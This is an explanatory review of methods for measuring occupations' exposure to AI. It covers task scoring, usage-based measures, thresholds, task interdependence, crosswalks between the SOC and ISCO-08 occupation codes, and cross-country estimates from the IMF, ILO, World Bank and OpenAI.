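The 2023 scores still appear in new research and official statistics. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published exposure categories for 831 occupations, built from five existing measures. Three of these are judgements of what AI could do: the Felten and Eloundou scores, and a set that GPT-3.5 produced with the Eloundou rubric. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that all three reflect AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier.

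Lund and colleagues estimate how much models have improved since GPT-4 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. By 2026, the best models scored about 26% higher. This confirms that the Eloundou scores describe a much weaker technology, but it does not mean that AI can do 26% more work, because the index has no natural zero.

Old scores no longer rank occupations reliably, because AI has improved more at some tasks than at others. Software that reads invoices or searches case law moves tasks from the E2 class into what AI can do today, but it hardly affects a hairdresser's tasks. Models have also become much better at scientific reasoning, so the low scores for jobs that depend on science are now doubtful. Between the ILO's two indices, scores rose for web developers and fell for clerks in only two years. The 2025 scores are also becoming outdated, because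 the researchers used models from 2024, before agents could handle long office tasks reliably.

Yin and colleagues' results show why rerunning the old rubric with a new model is risky. A higher score could come from better technology or from a model that tends to give higher scores, and the score alone cannot show which. To separate the two, researchers would need to have several models rate both the old and the new technology under the same instructions.

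Lund and colleagues describe two other approaches. Dominski and Lee's 2025 index scores occupations at five stages of AI, from narrow machine learning to agents, with an explicit description of the technology at each stage. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real remote-work projects instead of predicting what they can do. When it came out in 2025, the best agents completed 2.5% of the sampled tasks acceptably. That figure quickly went out of date, but researchers can repeat the test whenever a new model appears. Its main weakness is limited coverage, because testing an agent on real projects costs far more than rating a sentence from O\*NET.

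### Scores from observed use

AI companies can see what people use their models for. Anthropic (2026) published a measure called "observed exposure", in which Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combine O\*NET's tasks, records of how people use Claude, and the Eloundou ratings. Mouchel and colleagues give the formula for a task's score, which in slightly simplified notation is:

r_i = 1[use_i ≥ 100] × 1[β_i ≥ 0.5] × a_i

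Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. A task gets a score only if Anthropic has recorded at least 100 work-related uses, about 0.0025% of traffic, and it is in E1 or E2 in the 2023 ratings. The last term, a_i, runs from 0.5 to 1 and is higher when people hand the task over to Claude than when they use Claude as a helper. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the estimated time each one takes.

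Suppose people in an occupation spend 40% of their time on a task that users hand over to Claude entirely, 20% on a task that users only get Claude's help with, and 40% on tasks with no recorded use. The occupation scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Massenkoff and McCrory found that the 2023 ratings had classed 97% of the tasks they observed as E1 or E2. GPT-4 had put only 56% of all tasks in those classes, so the ratings were a useful guide to where people would use AI. But the records lack many tasks that AI could speed up, such as authorising a drug refill and sending the details to a pharmacy. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match had a score above zero.

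A score of zero is hard to interpret because AI may be unable to help with the task, people may not have tried using it, or they may use another product. Lawyers, for instance, often use specialist legal services that Anthropic cannot observe. The formula also relies on ratings from 2023. If GPT-4 rated a task E0 then, the task's score stays at zero however many people now use Claude for it, so the measure is poorly suited to finding tasks that AI has only recently become able to do.

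Researchers at Microsoft built a similar measure from conversations with the company's assistant, Copilot. They matched conversations to O\*NET's broader work activities and accounted for whether the model succeeded and how much of the activity it covered. The measure does not require a rating from 2023, but it still describes only one company's users.

BLS uses the Anthropic and Microsoft measures alongside the three older ones. It converts each measure to a percentile rank, takes separate median ranks for the judgements and the usage measures, and groups occupations into four categories from "low" to "very high". Using ranks corrects for raters who give higher scores overall, but not for raters who order occupations differently or for judgements that all date from the same period.

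### Scores from current evidence

A language model that rates a task from its description alone relies on what it learned in training about AI and that kind of work. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argue that this is a poor basis for scores that influence policy. They say researchers should use evidence that others can inspect and reassess the scores regularly.

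In *Who Counts as Exposed*, Mouchel and colleagues put this into practice using about 32,000 news articles from January 2025 to June 2026 and 21,000 research abstracts. For each of 18,796 tasks in O\*NET, a search system finds up to five relevant passages, or none if nothing is close enough. The passages then go to seven openly available models, along with facts about the occupation, such as how often people work face to face and how much exactness matters.

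Each model must split the task into two to five parts, decide which part takes most of the time, and rate the task on that basis. If a nurse examines a wound and writes a note about it, and the examination takes most of the time, the whole task does not count as exposed just because AI can write the note. The models also write down their reasons and list the passages they used.

The researchers published one version that combines the seven models and another that weights them to match Anthropic's usage scores. The weighted version shares some weaknesses with the usage data, including the filter from 2023, and it moves exposure further towards well-paid occupations.

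The rankings can be checked against the recorded use of Claude and a separate classification of physical tasks. The combined models did better than the 2023 ratings on both, although part of their advantage across all tasks came from using finer scores than 0, 0.5 and 1. The retrieved evidence and extra instructions mainly changed the level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking. This weakens the case that evidence makes the scores more accurate, at least with these sources. News reports can repeat companies' promotional claims, and they cover some occupations much more than others.

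The evidence makes the scores easier to check and update. Readers can look up the passages and reasoning behind a rating, which they cannot do for GPT-4's labels from 2023. The researchers also designed the system to run on a schedule and save each set of results, so that anyone can compare two editions task by task. These comparisons show changes in AI most clearly if the models and instructions used for scoring stay the same and only the evidence changes.

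## From task scores to a share of jobs

Researchers who agree on every task score can still publish very different figures for the same workforce. Suppose an office clerk's week consists of five tasks:

| Task | Share of time | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data entry | 30% | 1 |
| Letters | 20% | 1 |
| Scheduling | 20% | 0.5 |
| Filing | 20% | 0.5 |
| Visitors | 10% | 0 |

As in the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, a task gets 1 if AI alone can speed it up and 0.5 if the AI needs extra software to do so. Scheduling, for example, gets 0.5 because the AI would need access to everyone's calendar.

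Weighting each score by the time its task takes gives the clerk's job a score of 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0, or 0.70. A plain average of the five scores is 0.60, because it gives visitors a fifth of the weight although they take up only a tenth of the week. Changing the credit for half-scores has a larger effect. With time weights, the job scores 0.50 if half-scores count as 0 and 0.90 if they count as 1.

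Now suppose that clerks, at 0.70, make up 50% of a country's workers. Shop assistants, at 0.40, make up another 40%, and farm workers, at 0.10, the remaining 10%. These figures all describe that country correctly:

| Rule | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average exposure across workers | 0.52 |
| Workers in occupations that score above 0.5 | 50% |
| Workers in occupations that score at least 0.4 | 90% |
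| Workers in occupations that score at least 0.1 | 100% |
| Workers in occupations where every task scores 1 | 0% |

The average of 0.52 and the share of 50% are close only by coincidence. If the clerks' score rose to 0.95, the average would rise to 0.65, but the share above 0.5 would stay at 50%. If the shop assistants' score rose from 0.40 to 0.51, the average would rise only to 0.56, but the share would rise to 90%. The wording of the threshold can also matter. With no credit for half-scores, the clerks score exactly 0.50, so they are counted if the threshold is "at least 0.5" but not if it is "above 0.5".

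### Time weights and half credit

O\*NET does not record how many hours people spend on each task, so researchers have to estimate the time weights. According to Mouchel and colleagues, Eloundou and colleagues weighted tasks by whether O\*NET lists them as core or supplemental, while Massenkoff and McCrory asked Claude to estimate the time. Mouchel and colleagues base their own weights on workers' reports to O\*NET of how relevant each task is and how often they do it. These weights, like those Arntz and colleagues took from PIAAC, can overstate the time spent on short, frequent tasks.

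Half credit has an odd effect when researchers combine it with a threshold of 0.5. Let a be the share of time on tasks that AI can speed up alone, b the share on tasks that need extra software, and c the share on unexposed tasks. The three add up to 1, so the occupation's score is:

a + b/2 = 0.5 + (a − c)/2

The score is above 0.5 whenever a is larger than c, whatever the value of b. An occupation with 2% of its time in a, 97% in b and 1% in c therefore counts as exposed, while one with 20% in a, 55% in b and 25% in c does not, although AI alone can speed up 20% of the work in the second occupation and only 2% in the first.

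### Counting replaceable tasks in Germany

*The impacts of digital transformation on the labour market* (Dengler and Matthes, 2018) estimates the share of German employees whose jobs were at risk of automation in 2013. The share was about 47% assuming that machines replace entire occupations, and 15% assuming that they replace only certain tasks.

The assessment covered about 8,000 tasks in roughly 4,000 occupations listed in BERUFENET, the German careers database. *The Impact of Digital Transformation on Regional Labour Markets in Germany* (Kropp and Dengler, 2019) explains that three coders independently researched whether computers or computer-controlled machines could already do each task automatically. A task passed if a machine could do it by following programmable rules, a test much like the 2003 definition of routine work. According to *The impacts of digitalisation on the working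 environment* (Dengler, 2016), sorting and calculating passed, but managing and advising did not because computers could only support them. An occupation's "substitution potential" is the share of its tasks that pass. The 15% figure refers to employees in occupations where this share is above 70%, the same cut-off that Frey and Osborne applied to their probabilities.

Dengler and Matthes's result is close to the 12% that Arntz and colleagues estimated for Germany, but it does not depend on the 70 American labels or on a regression that could pull scores towards the middle. It is therefore better evidence that few jobs consisted mainly of tasks that machines could do at the time.

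The German data also include figures that could have made a more alarming headline. Dengler reports that in 2013 computers could do about 45% of the tasks in unskilled occupations, and about the same share in occupations that usually require at least two years of training. Many people evidently had jobs that computers could partly do but that fell below the cut-off.

By 2016 the share of employees above the cut-off had risen from 15% to 25%. Kropp and Dengler attribute this partly to technologies that had recently come to market, such as mobile robots that work alongside people, machine learning and 3D printing. Software could now check insurance applications without human help, and 3D printers could make dental prostheses. A cut-off can exaggerate such progress. An occupation in which machines can do seven of ten tasks scores 70% and does not count, but if machines become able to do one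 more, everyone in the occupation is counted.

Changes in the work itself can also lower a score. Dengler and Matthes (2018), in *Substitution potential of occupations*, reported a slight decline for IT and science occupations, whose job profiles had changed considerably. They found that most occupations were changing more slowly than the technology.

Even within one country, the same task scores can produce very different shares because employment weights differ. In Germany in 2016, the share of employees above the cut-off ranged from 14% in Vorpommern-Rügen, a district on the Baltic coast where many people work in tourism and care, to 51% in Dingolfing-Landau, where many work in manufacturing.

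Kropp and Dengler concede that the method may overstate the share of automatable jobs, because it ignores differences between workers in the same occupation. It also counts tasks instead of hours, so an occupation would count as highly replaceable if machines could do eight of its ten tasks, even if the other two filled most of the day.

Scores for whole jobs and scores built from tasks can also differ greatly for a single occupation. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* re-estimated the score for each of Frey and Osborne's occupations from related tasks in other occupations. The score for compensation and benefits managers fell from 96% to 9.1%, while the score for supervisors of production workers rose from 1.6% to 83%. The new scores may be wrong, because they are derived from the same published scores.

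### Which choices change who counts as exposed

In *Who Counts as Exposed*, Mouchel and colleagues varied the credit for partly exposed tasks in both versions of their index and in the 2023 ratings. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit | 2023 ratings | New index | New index, weighted to match Claude usage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
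| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The count of exposed workers from the 2023 ratings varies more than thirteenfold with the choice of credit, because GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in the classes that get partial credit. The seven newer models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in those classes, so the choice affects their results less. With no credit for these tasks, both new versions give a higher count than the 2023 ratings, but with full credit both give a much lower one.

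Even the ranking of occupations depends on how much credit is given to tasks that need software not yet built. The version weighted to match Claude usage and the 2023 ratings have a rank correlation of 0.92 at half credit but only 0.54 with no credit. Mouchel and colleagues regard the right amount as a value judgement, but once someone builds the software, researchers can settle part of the question by testing whether it halves the time a task takes.

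The information given to the models also had a large effect. Adding the retrieved passages, the facts about the workplace and the instructions to judge each task by its most time-consuming part lowered the number of exposed workers from 69.0 million to 39.0 million in the unweighted version. In the weighted version, it moved 136 occupations below the threshold and none above it. Mouchel and colleagues added all three at once, so their results do not show which had the largest effect.

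Some occupations' scores changed greatly between the 2023 ratings and the weighted index. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Exposure also became more concentrated among well-paid workers. The share of workers above the threshold fell from 4.7% to 0.5% in the lowest-paid fifth of the workforce and rose from 34.2% to 38.4% in the highest-paid fifth. A government that used the new index to decide who gets retraining would therefore offer almost none to the lowest-paid workers.

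Matching the scores to Claude usage causes part of this shift, so Mouchel and colleagues recommend the unweighted version for measuring what AI can do rather than who already uses it.

### When tasks depend on one another

A weighted average adds up tasks as if each one contributed to the job separately. If the work a machine cannot do is essential, a firm with ten clerks may still need all ten, so the clerk's score of 0.70 does not necessarily mean that the firm could manage with three.

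In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb model a job's output as the product of how well each task is done, so one badly done task can ruin the rest. The name refers to the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each worker has a fixed amount of time, so automating one task leaves more time for the others.

Suppose a lawyer spends half the week reviewing documents and half on strategy. The quality of each task equals the share of the week it gets, and the value of the lawyer's service is the product of the two qualities, 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Software then takes over the reviewing at the same quality of 0.5, and the lawyer spends the whole week on strategy, so the value doubles to 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. An exposure score would class half of this job as exposed, but the automation has made the lawyer's remaining work more valuable.

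Firms may keep fewer lawyers even if the lawyers' work becomes more valuable. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans points out that a better and cheaper service may attract more clients, but that there may also be less legal work to do.

A task that machines cannot do protects a job only if the employer cannot easily give that task to someone else. Suppose a firm has ten clerks who each spend a tenth of the week on visitors. Together, they spend the equivalent of one clerk's full working week on this task. If AI did everything else, the firm could keep one clerk to receive visitors and dismiss the other nine. Combining the work this way would be harder if each clerk's visitors wanted to discuss files that only that clerk knew.

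Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a different conclusion by looking at the order of tasks. A data scientist, in their example, defines a question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does several consecutive steps, the data scientist needs to check only the final output. The expected time for such a chain is:

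t / (q₁ × q₂ × …)

Here t is the time a person needs to direct the AI and check the last step, and each q is the probability that the AI gets one step right. The time rises as the probabilities fall because the person has to repeat failed attempts.

Suppose checking takes 60 minutes, whether the AI did one step or two, and the AI gets each step right 90% of the time. Using AI for the report alone takes 60 / 0.9, or 67 minutes. Using it for the analysis alone would also take 67 minutes, which is longer than the 40 minutes the data scientist needs to do it by hand. But using AI for both steps takes 60 / 0.81, or 74 minutes. Handing over the analysis along with the report adds 7 minutes and saves 40, so it makes sense even though the data scientist is faster at that step.

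Judging tasks one at a time can therefore understate how much work AI will take over and overstate how many jobs will disappear. The arrangement of tasks also matters, because five exposed steps in a row need one check, while five separated by other work need five checks.

Demirer and colleagues tested this with records of which tasks people use Claude for. O\*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so they had a language model put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. They also used 525 business processes, such as procurement, whose steps practitioners had already listed in order. In both samples, the steps that people used AI for were next to each other more often than they would be by chance. Among similar tasks in O\*NET, those immediately before or after a task that involved AI were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI themselves. That is a sizeable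 difference, since only 13% of all the tasks involved AI.

The evidence on scattered tasks is mixed. In the business processes, people used less AI where the exposed steps were more spread out, even when the share of exposed steps was the same. Among O\*NET occupations, the estimated effect was small and could have been due to chance. Demirer and colleagues think the results differ because the real order of work is easier to see in the business processes. That is plausible, but those processes cover a narrow range of work, and matching their steps to O\*NET's ratings lost a lot of information.

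Telephone switching is a clearer historical case of tasks that were hard to separate. Feigenbaum and Gross studied why AT&T, the American telephone company, took nearly a century to automate it. Connecting calls was a narrow task, but nearly every other activity in the business depended on the operators who did it. AT&T had to adapt both its business and the machines before it could replace the operators.

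### The expertise that remains

A score also does not show whether AI would take over the hard or the easy parts of a job. Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), compared two occupations that both involved a lot of routine work when computers arrived. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost more demanding work, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give the changes between 1980 and 2018:

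| Occupation | Wages | Employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% |

Their explanation is that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all its remaining tasks. When machines take over the easy tasks, fewer people qualify and wages rise. If machines take over the hard tasks instead, more people can do the job, so employment rises and wages fall.

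Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 US occupations by comparing task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by looking for uncommon words specific to a field, assuming that specialised work needs specialised vocabulary. Wages generally rose and employment fell in occupations whose remaining tasks required more expertise, and the opposite generally happened where they required less. They acknowledge that another possible reason for the decline in accounting clerks is that each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

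Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey, who found that automation predicts stagnant wages and job losses only when it lowers the expertise required. This fits Autor and Thompson's account of wages but not of jobs, since they expect employment to grow in those occupations. The results for jobs may differ because job postings react to a new technology within months, while Autor and Thompson measured changes over almost four decades.

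### The defence of averages

Researchers who use averages mostly reply that they are not forecasting job losses. Murugan and colleagues acknowledge the objection that averaging may wrongly treat tasks as independent. They describe their national averages as a measure of how far a country's work overlaps with what AI can do. To support this, they show that the averages predict how much each country uses AI.

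Some of the critics' own results support this defence. Demirer and colleagues found that the simple share of exposed steps predicts AI use in both of their samples, including the one where the arrangement of steps made no clear difference. Autor and Thompson found that employment tended to fall in occupations that lost tasks and grow in those that gained them, separately from the effect of expertise. Gans still considers exposure scores useful because they "tell us where to look".

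Averages also need much less information than the alternatives. To apply the chain model properly, a researcher would have to know the order of tasks in every occupation, how reliably AI does each task, and how long the results take to check. Few employers could supply this information for their own staff, and collecting it for a whole country would be even harder.

This is a good defence of averages as a guide to where people will use AI, but it does not justify treating them as the share of workers employers could do without. That share also depends on demand and on how many tasks a job contains. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* therefore argues that people should worry more about trucking and warehousing. If a job is mostly one task, a machine that learns to do it leaves the worker with little else to do, even if the job's exposure score is low today.

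OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) adds two questions to exposure: whether a person is still central to the work, and whether lower prices would create enough extra demand to keep people employed. Across 921 occupations, it classifies 18% of US jobs as being at relatively high risk of automation and 24% as likely to be reorganised. Another 12% could grow, and 46% would change less in the near term. AI can do many of the tasks of lawyers and software developers, but the paper places both among the jobs likely to be reorganised because clients and employers still want someone to take responsibility. This classification is more informative than an average but requires more judgement, because how much people will insist on a human lawyer is at least as hard to score as whether AI can draft a contract.

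## Applying one set of scores to many countries

Most international comparisons give each occupation the same score in every country, so a bookkeeper in Nairobi gets the same score as one in New York. The only input that varies by country is the number of people in each occupation.

Take again the country where clerks (0.70) are half the workforce, shop assistants (0.40) are 40% and farm workers (0.10) are 10%. Its average exposure is 0.52. Suppose a second country has 10% clerks, 30% shop assistants and 60% farm workers. Its average is 0.07 + 0.12 + 0.06, or 0.25. With fixed scores, the gap between countries A and B depends only on how their workforces differ:

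n_A − n_B = Σ (s_jA − s_jB) e_j

Here e_j is the score of occupation j, and s_jA and s_jB are its shares of workers in the two countries. In the example, the larger share of clerks adds 0.28 to the gap, the larger share of shop assistants adds 0.04, and the smaller share of farm workers subtracts 0.05, for a total of 0.27.

If a rater gave every occupation 0.1 more, both averages would rise by 0.1 and the gap would stay the same. Generous raters therefore affect comparisons between countries less than they affect national levels. Once researchers apply a threshold, however, the same increase can change the gap. The first country's average is about twice the second's, but its share of workers in occupations that score above 0.5 is five times as large (50% compared with 10%).

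### From SOC to ISCO-08

Murugan and colleagues converted the American scores of Eloundou and colleagues to ISCO-08 in four steps:

1. They averaged the scores of O\*NET's eight-digit occupations to get scores for the six-digit codes of the 2018 SOC.
2. They converted these to the 2010 SOC, because the official American crosswalk to ISCO-08 dates from 2012 and uses the older codes.
3. They used that crosswalk to give each four-digit ISCO-08 occupation a score.
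4. They averaged the four-digit scores within each two-digit group, since many countries publish employment only at that level.

The matches in the third step are many-to-many. ISCO-08 has one category for hairdressers and barbers, while SOC has two. Frey and Osborne gave hairdressers a probability of 0.11 and barbers 0.80, so a plain average gives the ISCO-08 category 0.46. If nine out of ten people in the category are hairdressers, a weighted average gives 0.18. With a cut-off of 0.7, barbers are at high risk in the original data, but under either average nobody in the combined category is.

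SOC also combines farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers under one code, while ISCO-08 separates managers of large farms, people who work their own land for the market, and subsistence farmers. A researcher could therefore give an American ranch manager's score to a family that grows maize for its own use.

The official crosswalk flags partial matches, but it does not show how many workers each match covers. Murugan and colleagues took plain averages at every step. As a check, they divided the weight of each American occupation equally among its ISCO-08 matches. This raised the correlation between the converted scores and the ILO–NASK index only from 0.954 to 0.957. That index needs no crosswalk because its scores already use ISCO-08. The averaging method probably matters more for Frey and Osborne's probabilities, many of which are close to 0 or 1.

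Moving to two digits loses more detail, because the 427 four-digit occupations scored in the ILO–NASK index are reduced to 40 groups. Group 26, for legal, social and cultural professionals, includes lawyers (2611) as well as musicians, singers and composers (2652). Murugan and colleagues give the group the unweighted average of its occupations' scores, so a country with many lawyers and few musicians gets the same group score as a country with the opposite mix.

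### Frey and Osborne's probabilities in Europe

Researchers soon applied the probabilities for 702 American occupations to European workforces. Mika Pajarinen and Petri Rouvinen estimated in *Computerization Threatens One Third of Finnish Employment* (2014) that 35% of Finnish jobs were at high risk. Carsten Brzeski and Inga Burk put the German share at 59% in *Die Roboter kommen* (2015). Jeremy Bowles compared EU countries in *The Computerisation of European Jobs* (2014) and found shares from about 45% to over 60%, with Sweden near the bottom of the range and Romania at the top.

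Estimates for Germany alone vary too much to support the conclusion that German jobs are much more automatable than Finnish ones. Bowles put Germany at about 51%, while a 2015 study by Holger Bonin, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, which also transferred Frey and Osborne's probabilities directly to Germany, put it at 42%. The three German estimates differ by up to 17 percentage points, although they use the same probabilities and were made within a couple of years of each other. The spread must come from the crosswalks, the employment data and the rule for turning probabilities into a share of jobs.

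National figures from separate studies are therefore a poor basis for ranking countries. Bowles's comparison is more useful because it treats every country the same way. The poorer EU members, in the south and east, generally had larger shares of jobs at risk.

### The IMF's adjustment for complementarity

A judge and a filing clerk both work with documents all day, so both get high scores on most measures of exposure to AI. In *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) tried to separate such cases by also scoring each occupation for complementarity, which is how far AI is likely to support the worker instead of taking over the work. This second score is based on how much training the job requires and on O\*NET's information about the job's setting, such as how serious a mistake would be and how much responsibility the worker has for other people. Judges score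 high on complementarity because people are unlikely to let software decide cases by itself.

Pizzinelli and colleagues started from the ability-based exposure scores of Felten and colleagues and lowered them, more so for occupations with higher complementarity. They compared the United States and the United Kingdom with Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. Before the adjustment, exposure was higher in the two rich countries because a larger share of workers there are professionals and managers. The adjustment narrowed the gap because those occupations also tend to have high complementarity.

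Cazzaniga (2024), in *Gen-AI*, the IMF discussion note behind the widely quoted claim that AI will affect 40% of jobs worldwide, uses the two scores to sort occupations into groups. An occupation counts as exposed if its exposure is above the median for all occupations, and as complementary if its complementarity is above the median. The share of workers most at risk of displacement is then:

D = Σ s_j × 1[A_j > A\*] × 1[θ_j ≤ θ\*]

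Here s_j is occupation j's share of employment, A_j is its exposure, θ_j is its complementarity, and A\* and θ\* are the medians. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise.

| Country group | Exposed | Exposed, high complementarity | Exposed, low complementarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced economies | 60% | 27% | 33% |
| Emerging markets | 40% | 16% | 24% |
| Low-income countries | 26% | 8% | 18% |

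The IMF's 60% figure means that 60% of workers in advanced economies are in the more exposed half of occupations. Because the cut-off is a median, half of all occupations count as exposed by definition, and they would even if AI were much better or much worse. The figure therefore does not mean that AI can do 60% of the work in these economies, or even a large part of the work in 60% of jobs. The IMF's results are useful for comparing countries but not for judging how much AI can do.

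Complementarity is also harder to measure than exposure. It depends on what employers, customers and regulators will accept, and O\*NET's descriptions of American workplaces provide only indirect evidence of that. A hospital with two doctors for a whole district might let software make decisions that an American hospital would leave to a specialist.

### The ILO's scores by income group

The ILO–NASK index uses fixed cut-offs for task scores and gives lower figures than the IMF's. An occupation counts as exposed if it falls into any of the four gradients. In the ILO's 2025 estimates, Gmyrek and colleagues estimate the exposed share of employment at 34% in high-income countries, 25% in upper-middle-income countries, 20% in lower-middle-income countries and 11% in low-income countries.

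Their 2026 update, which covers 135 countries, puts the exposed share of jobs at about 32% in high-income countries and 15% in low-income ones. Both sets of estimates use the same occupation scores, so they differ because of the countries included, the employment data, and the way researchers filled gaps in those data. These choices affect the estimates for low-income countries more. The exposed share in high-income countries is about three times that in low-income countries in the 2025 estimates, but only about twice in the update.

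For countries without four-digit occupation codes, Gmyrek and colleagues borrowed the missing detail from similar "donor" countries:

1. They described each country by its employment in the nine or ten broadest occupational groups, its internet use, its region, its income per person and its population, and put these measures on a common scale.
2. For each country without detailed codes, they found the closest match among the 50 that had them.
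3. They calculated the donor's average exposure within each broader occupational group, using the most detailed level that the other country's data allowed.
4. They applied those averages to the other country's own employment counts.

Suppose a country reports that 5% of its workers are in group 33, business and administration associate professionals, but not how many are bookkeepers or estate agents. If 60% of the donor's workers in that group have exposed jobs, the group adds 60% of 5%, or 3 percentage points, to the country's estimated share of workers in exposed jobs.

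Using a donor country's mix of detailed occupations within each broad group is better than giving every detailed occupation equal weight, because the donor's mix actually exists somewhere. But it hides any difference between the country and its donor within those groups. The matching also creates some of the relation between income and the estimates, because income per person helps determine the donor, and a poor country will usually be matched with another poor country. The relation is still unlikely to come only from the matching, because each country's own counts of farmers, clerks and professionals also enter the estimate.

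The share of jobs exposed ranges from at least 30% in the United States and France to 10% or less in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Differences between countries are much smaller among people with similar education. Among college graduates, 32.5% are exposed in low-income countries and 37.7% in high-income ones. Much of the national gap therefore reflects differences in the share of people who are graduates, though fixed scores don't capture any differences in what those graduates do at work.

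The estimates also separate jobs that AI might automate from jobs in which it is more likely to help. About 8% of employment in the 135 countries is in Gradients 3 and 4, where most or many tasks have high scores, and about 17% is in Gradients 1 and 2, where people would keep more of the work. The share in Gradients 3 and 4 rises steeply with national income, mainly because rich countries have more clerks and professionals, while the share in Gradients 1 and 2 varies much less. In high-income countries, about 17% of women and 11% of men work in Gradients 3 and 4, compared with less than 3% of each in low-income countries.

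In its headline figures, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2% of existing jobs in high-income countries and 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. The report's figures by income group are adapted from the work of Gmyrek and colleagues, so they do not independently confirm it. When announcing the findings, the World Bank (2026) also estimated that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 18.7% of jobs in high-income countries and 16.2% in developing ones.

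The IMF and World Bank figures agree that rich countries are more exposed, but they disagree about which kind of exposure is more unequal.

| Measure | Richer countries | Poorer countries | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMF: exposed, low complementarity | 33% | 18% | 1.8 |
| IMF: exposed, high complementarity | 27% | 8% | 3.4 |
| World Bank: AI could automate | 14.2% | 4.5% | 3.2 |
| World Bank: AI could raise productivity | 18.7% | 16.2% | 1.2 |

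The pattern probably reverses because the two methods put different people in the favourable group. The IMF's complementary jobs include many managers and professionals, such as lawyers, judges and surgeons, and rich countries have far more of them. Gradients 1 and 2 also include shop assistants and drivers, who are common almost everywhere. The IMF rows for poorer countries cover only low-income countries, while the World Bank rows combine low- and middle-income countries, but that difference cannot explain the reversal.

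The IMF's results suggest that poor countries have a worse balance of risk and benefit from AI than rich ones, while the World Bank's suggest the opposite. Comparing the scores cannot show which is right, because the two methods define "complementary" differently. In the IMF's method, it means that society will probably keep a person in charge of the work, while in the World Bank's it means that AI can do only some of the tasks.

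### Results for 141 countries

Murugan and colleagues combined the ILO–NASK scores with two-digit employment counts for 141 countries. They report average exposure instead of the share above a cut-off. The data do not cover some large economies, including China, Canada and Saudi Arabia.

Luxembourg and Singapore have the highest average scores, both about 0.37. In Luxembourg, which has an unusually large financial sector, business and administration professionals and associate professionals account for 38.7% of total exposure. Burundi has the lowest average, 0.14, and only 3.1% of its workers have white-collar jobs. Subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for 69.3% of its total exposure despite their low scores, because they make up so much of the workforce.

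Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with suitable data. In the Philippines, for example, the average score is 0.30 for women and 0.22 for men, because many women work in offices, sales and services. India is an exception, with 0.20 for women and 0.22 for men, because more women there work in farming and household businesses.

The World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* summarises a 25-country comparison that also found lower exposure in low-income countries, but found that women were more exposed than men only in high-income and upper-middle-income countries. The two studies use different exposure scores and sets of countries, so the result for women in poorer countries is less certain than the 126 out of 138 suggests.

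The scores are usually averaged by number of workers, which is the better way to estimate how many people do exposed work. They can also be weighted by wages, which better estimates how much income depends on that work. White-collar jobs provide 61% of employment and 74.2% of total wages in the United States, compared with 14% and 30.4% in India. A wage-weighted average would therefore make India look more exposed than the usual average does.

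Some countries also depend on wages that their citizens earn abroad. Tajikistan's direct exposure is only 0.22, but it received remittances equal to 47.9% of GDP in 2024, mostly from Russia, whose exposure is 0.30. Murugan and colleagues calculate that counting remittances raises Tajikistan's figure to 0.30. This seems too high, because it is about the same as Russia's own score. Giving Russia's score a weight of 47.9% and Tajikistan's direct exposure the rest would produce about 0.26.

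Another problem with using Russia's average is that migrants do not have the same mix of jobs as Russia's workforce as a whole. A Tajik builder in Moscow is probably much less exposed than the average Russian worker. The channel is real, but measuring how much it matters would require data on migrants' occupations.

### OpenAI's classification in the EU

*The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* (Richmond, 2026) extends OpenAI's four-way classification of American jobs to the EU's 27 member states. It puts 14% of employment in jobs with higher automation potential, 27% in jobs likely to be reorganised, 12% in jobs that may grow, and 47% in jobs with less immediate change. The American figures were 18%, 24%, 12% and 46%.

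The calculation starts from technical exposure scores for American occupations and uses the official crosswalk between O\*NET and the European database ESCO. Of the 4,210 links between occupations, only 498 are exact matches, and almost half are "broad" matches. Exact matches get a weight of 1.00 and broad matches 0.70, with other kinds in between. A poor match therefore counts for less when there is a better one, but an ESCO occupation with only one match takes the matched American occupation's score, however poor the match is.

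Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, supplies employment only for two-digit occupation groups. Richmond divides each group among detailed occupations using the number of workers in the matching O\*NET occupations. Richmond applies the same division in every member state, which assumes that lawyers and musicians make up the same shares of group 26 in Portugal as in Sweden.

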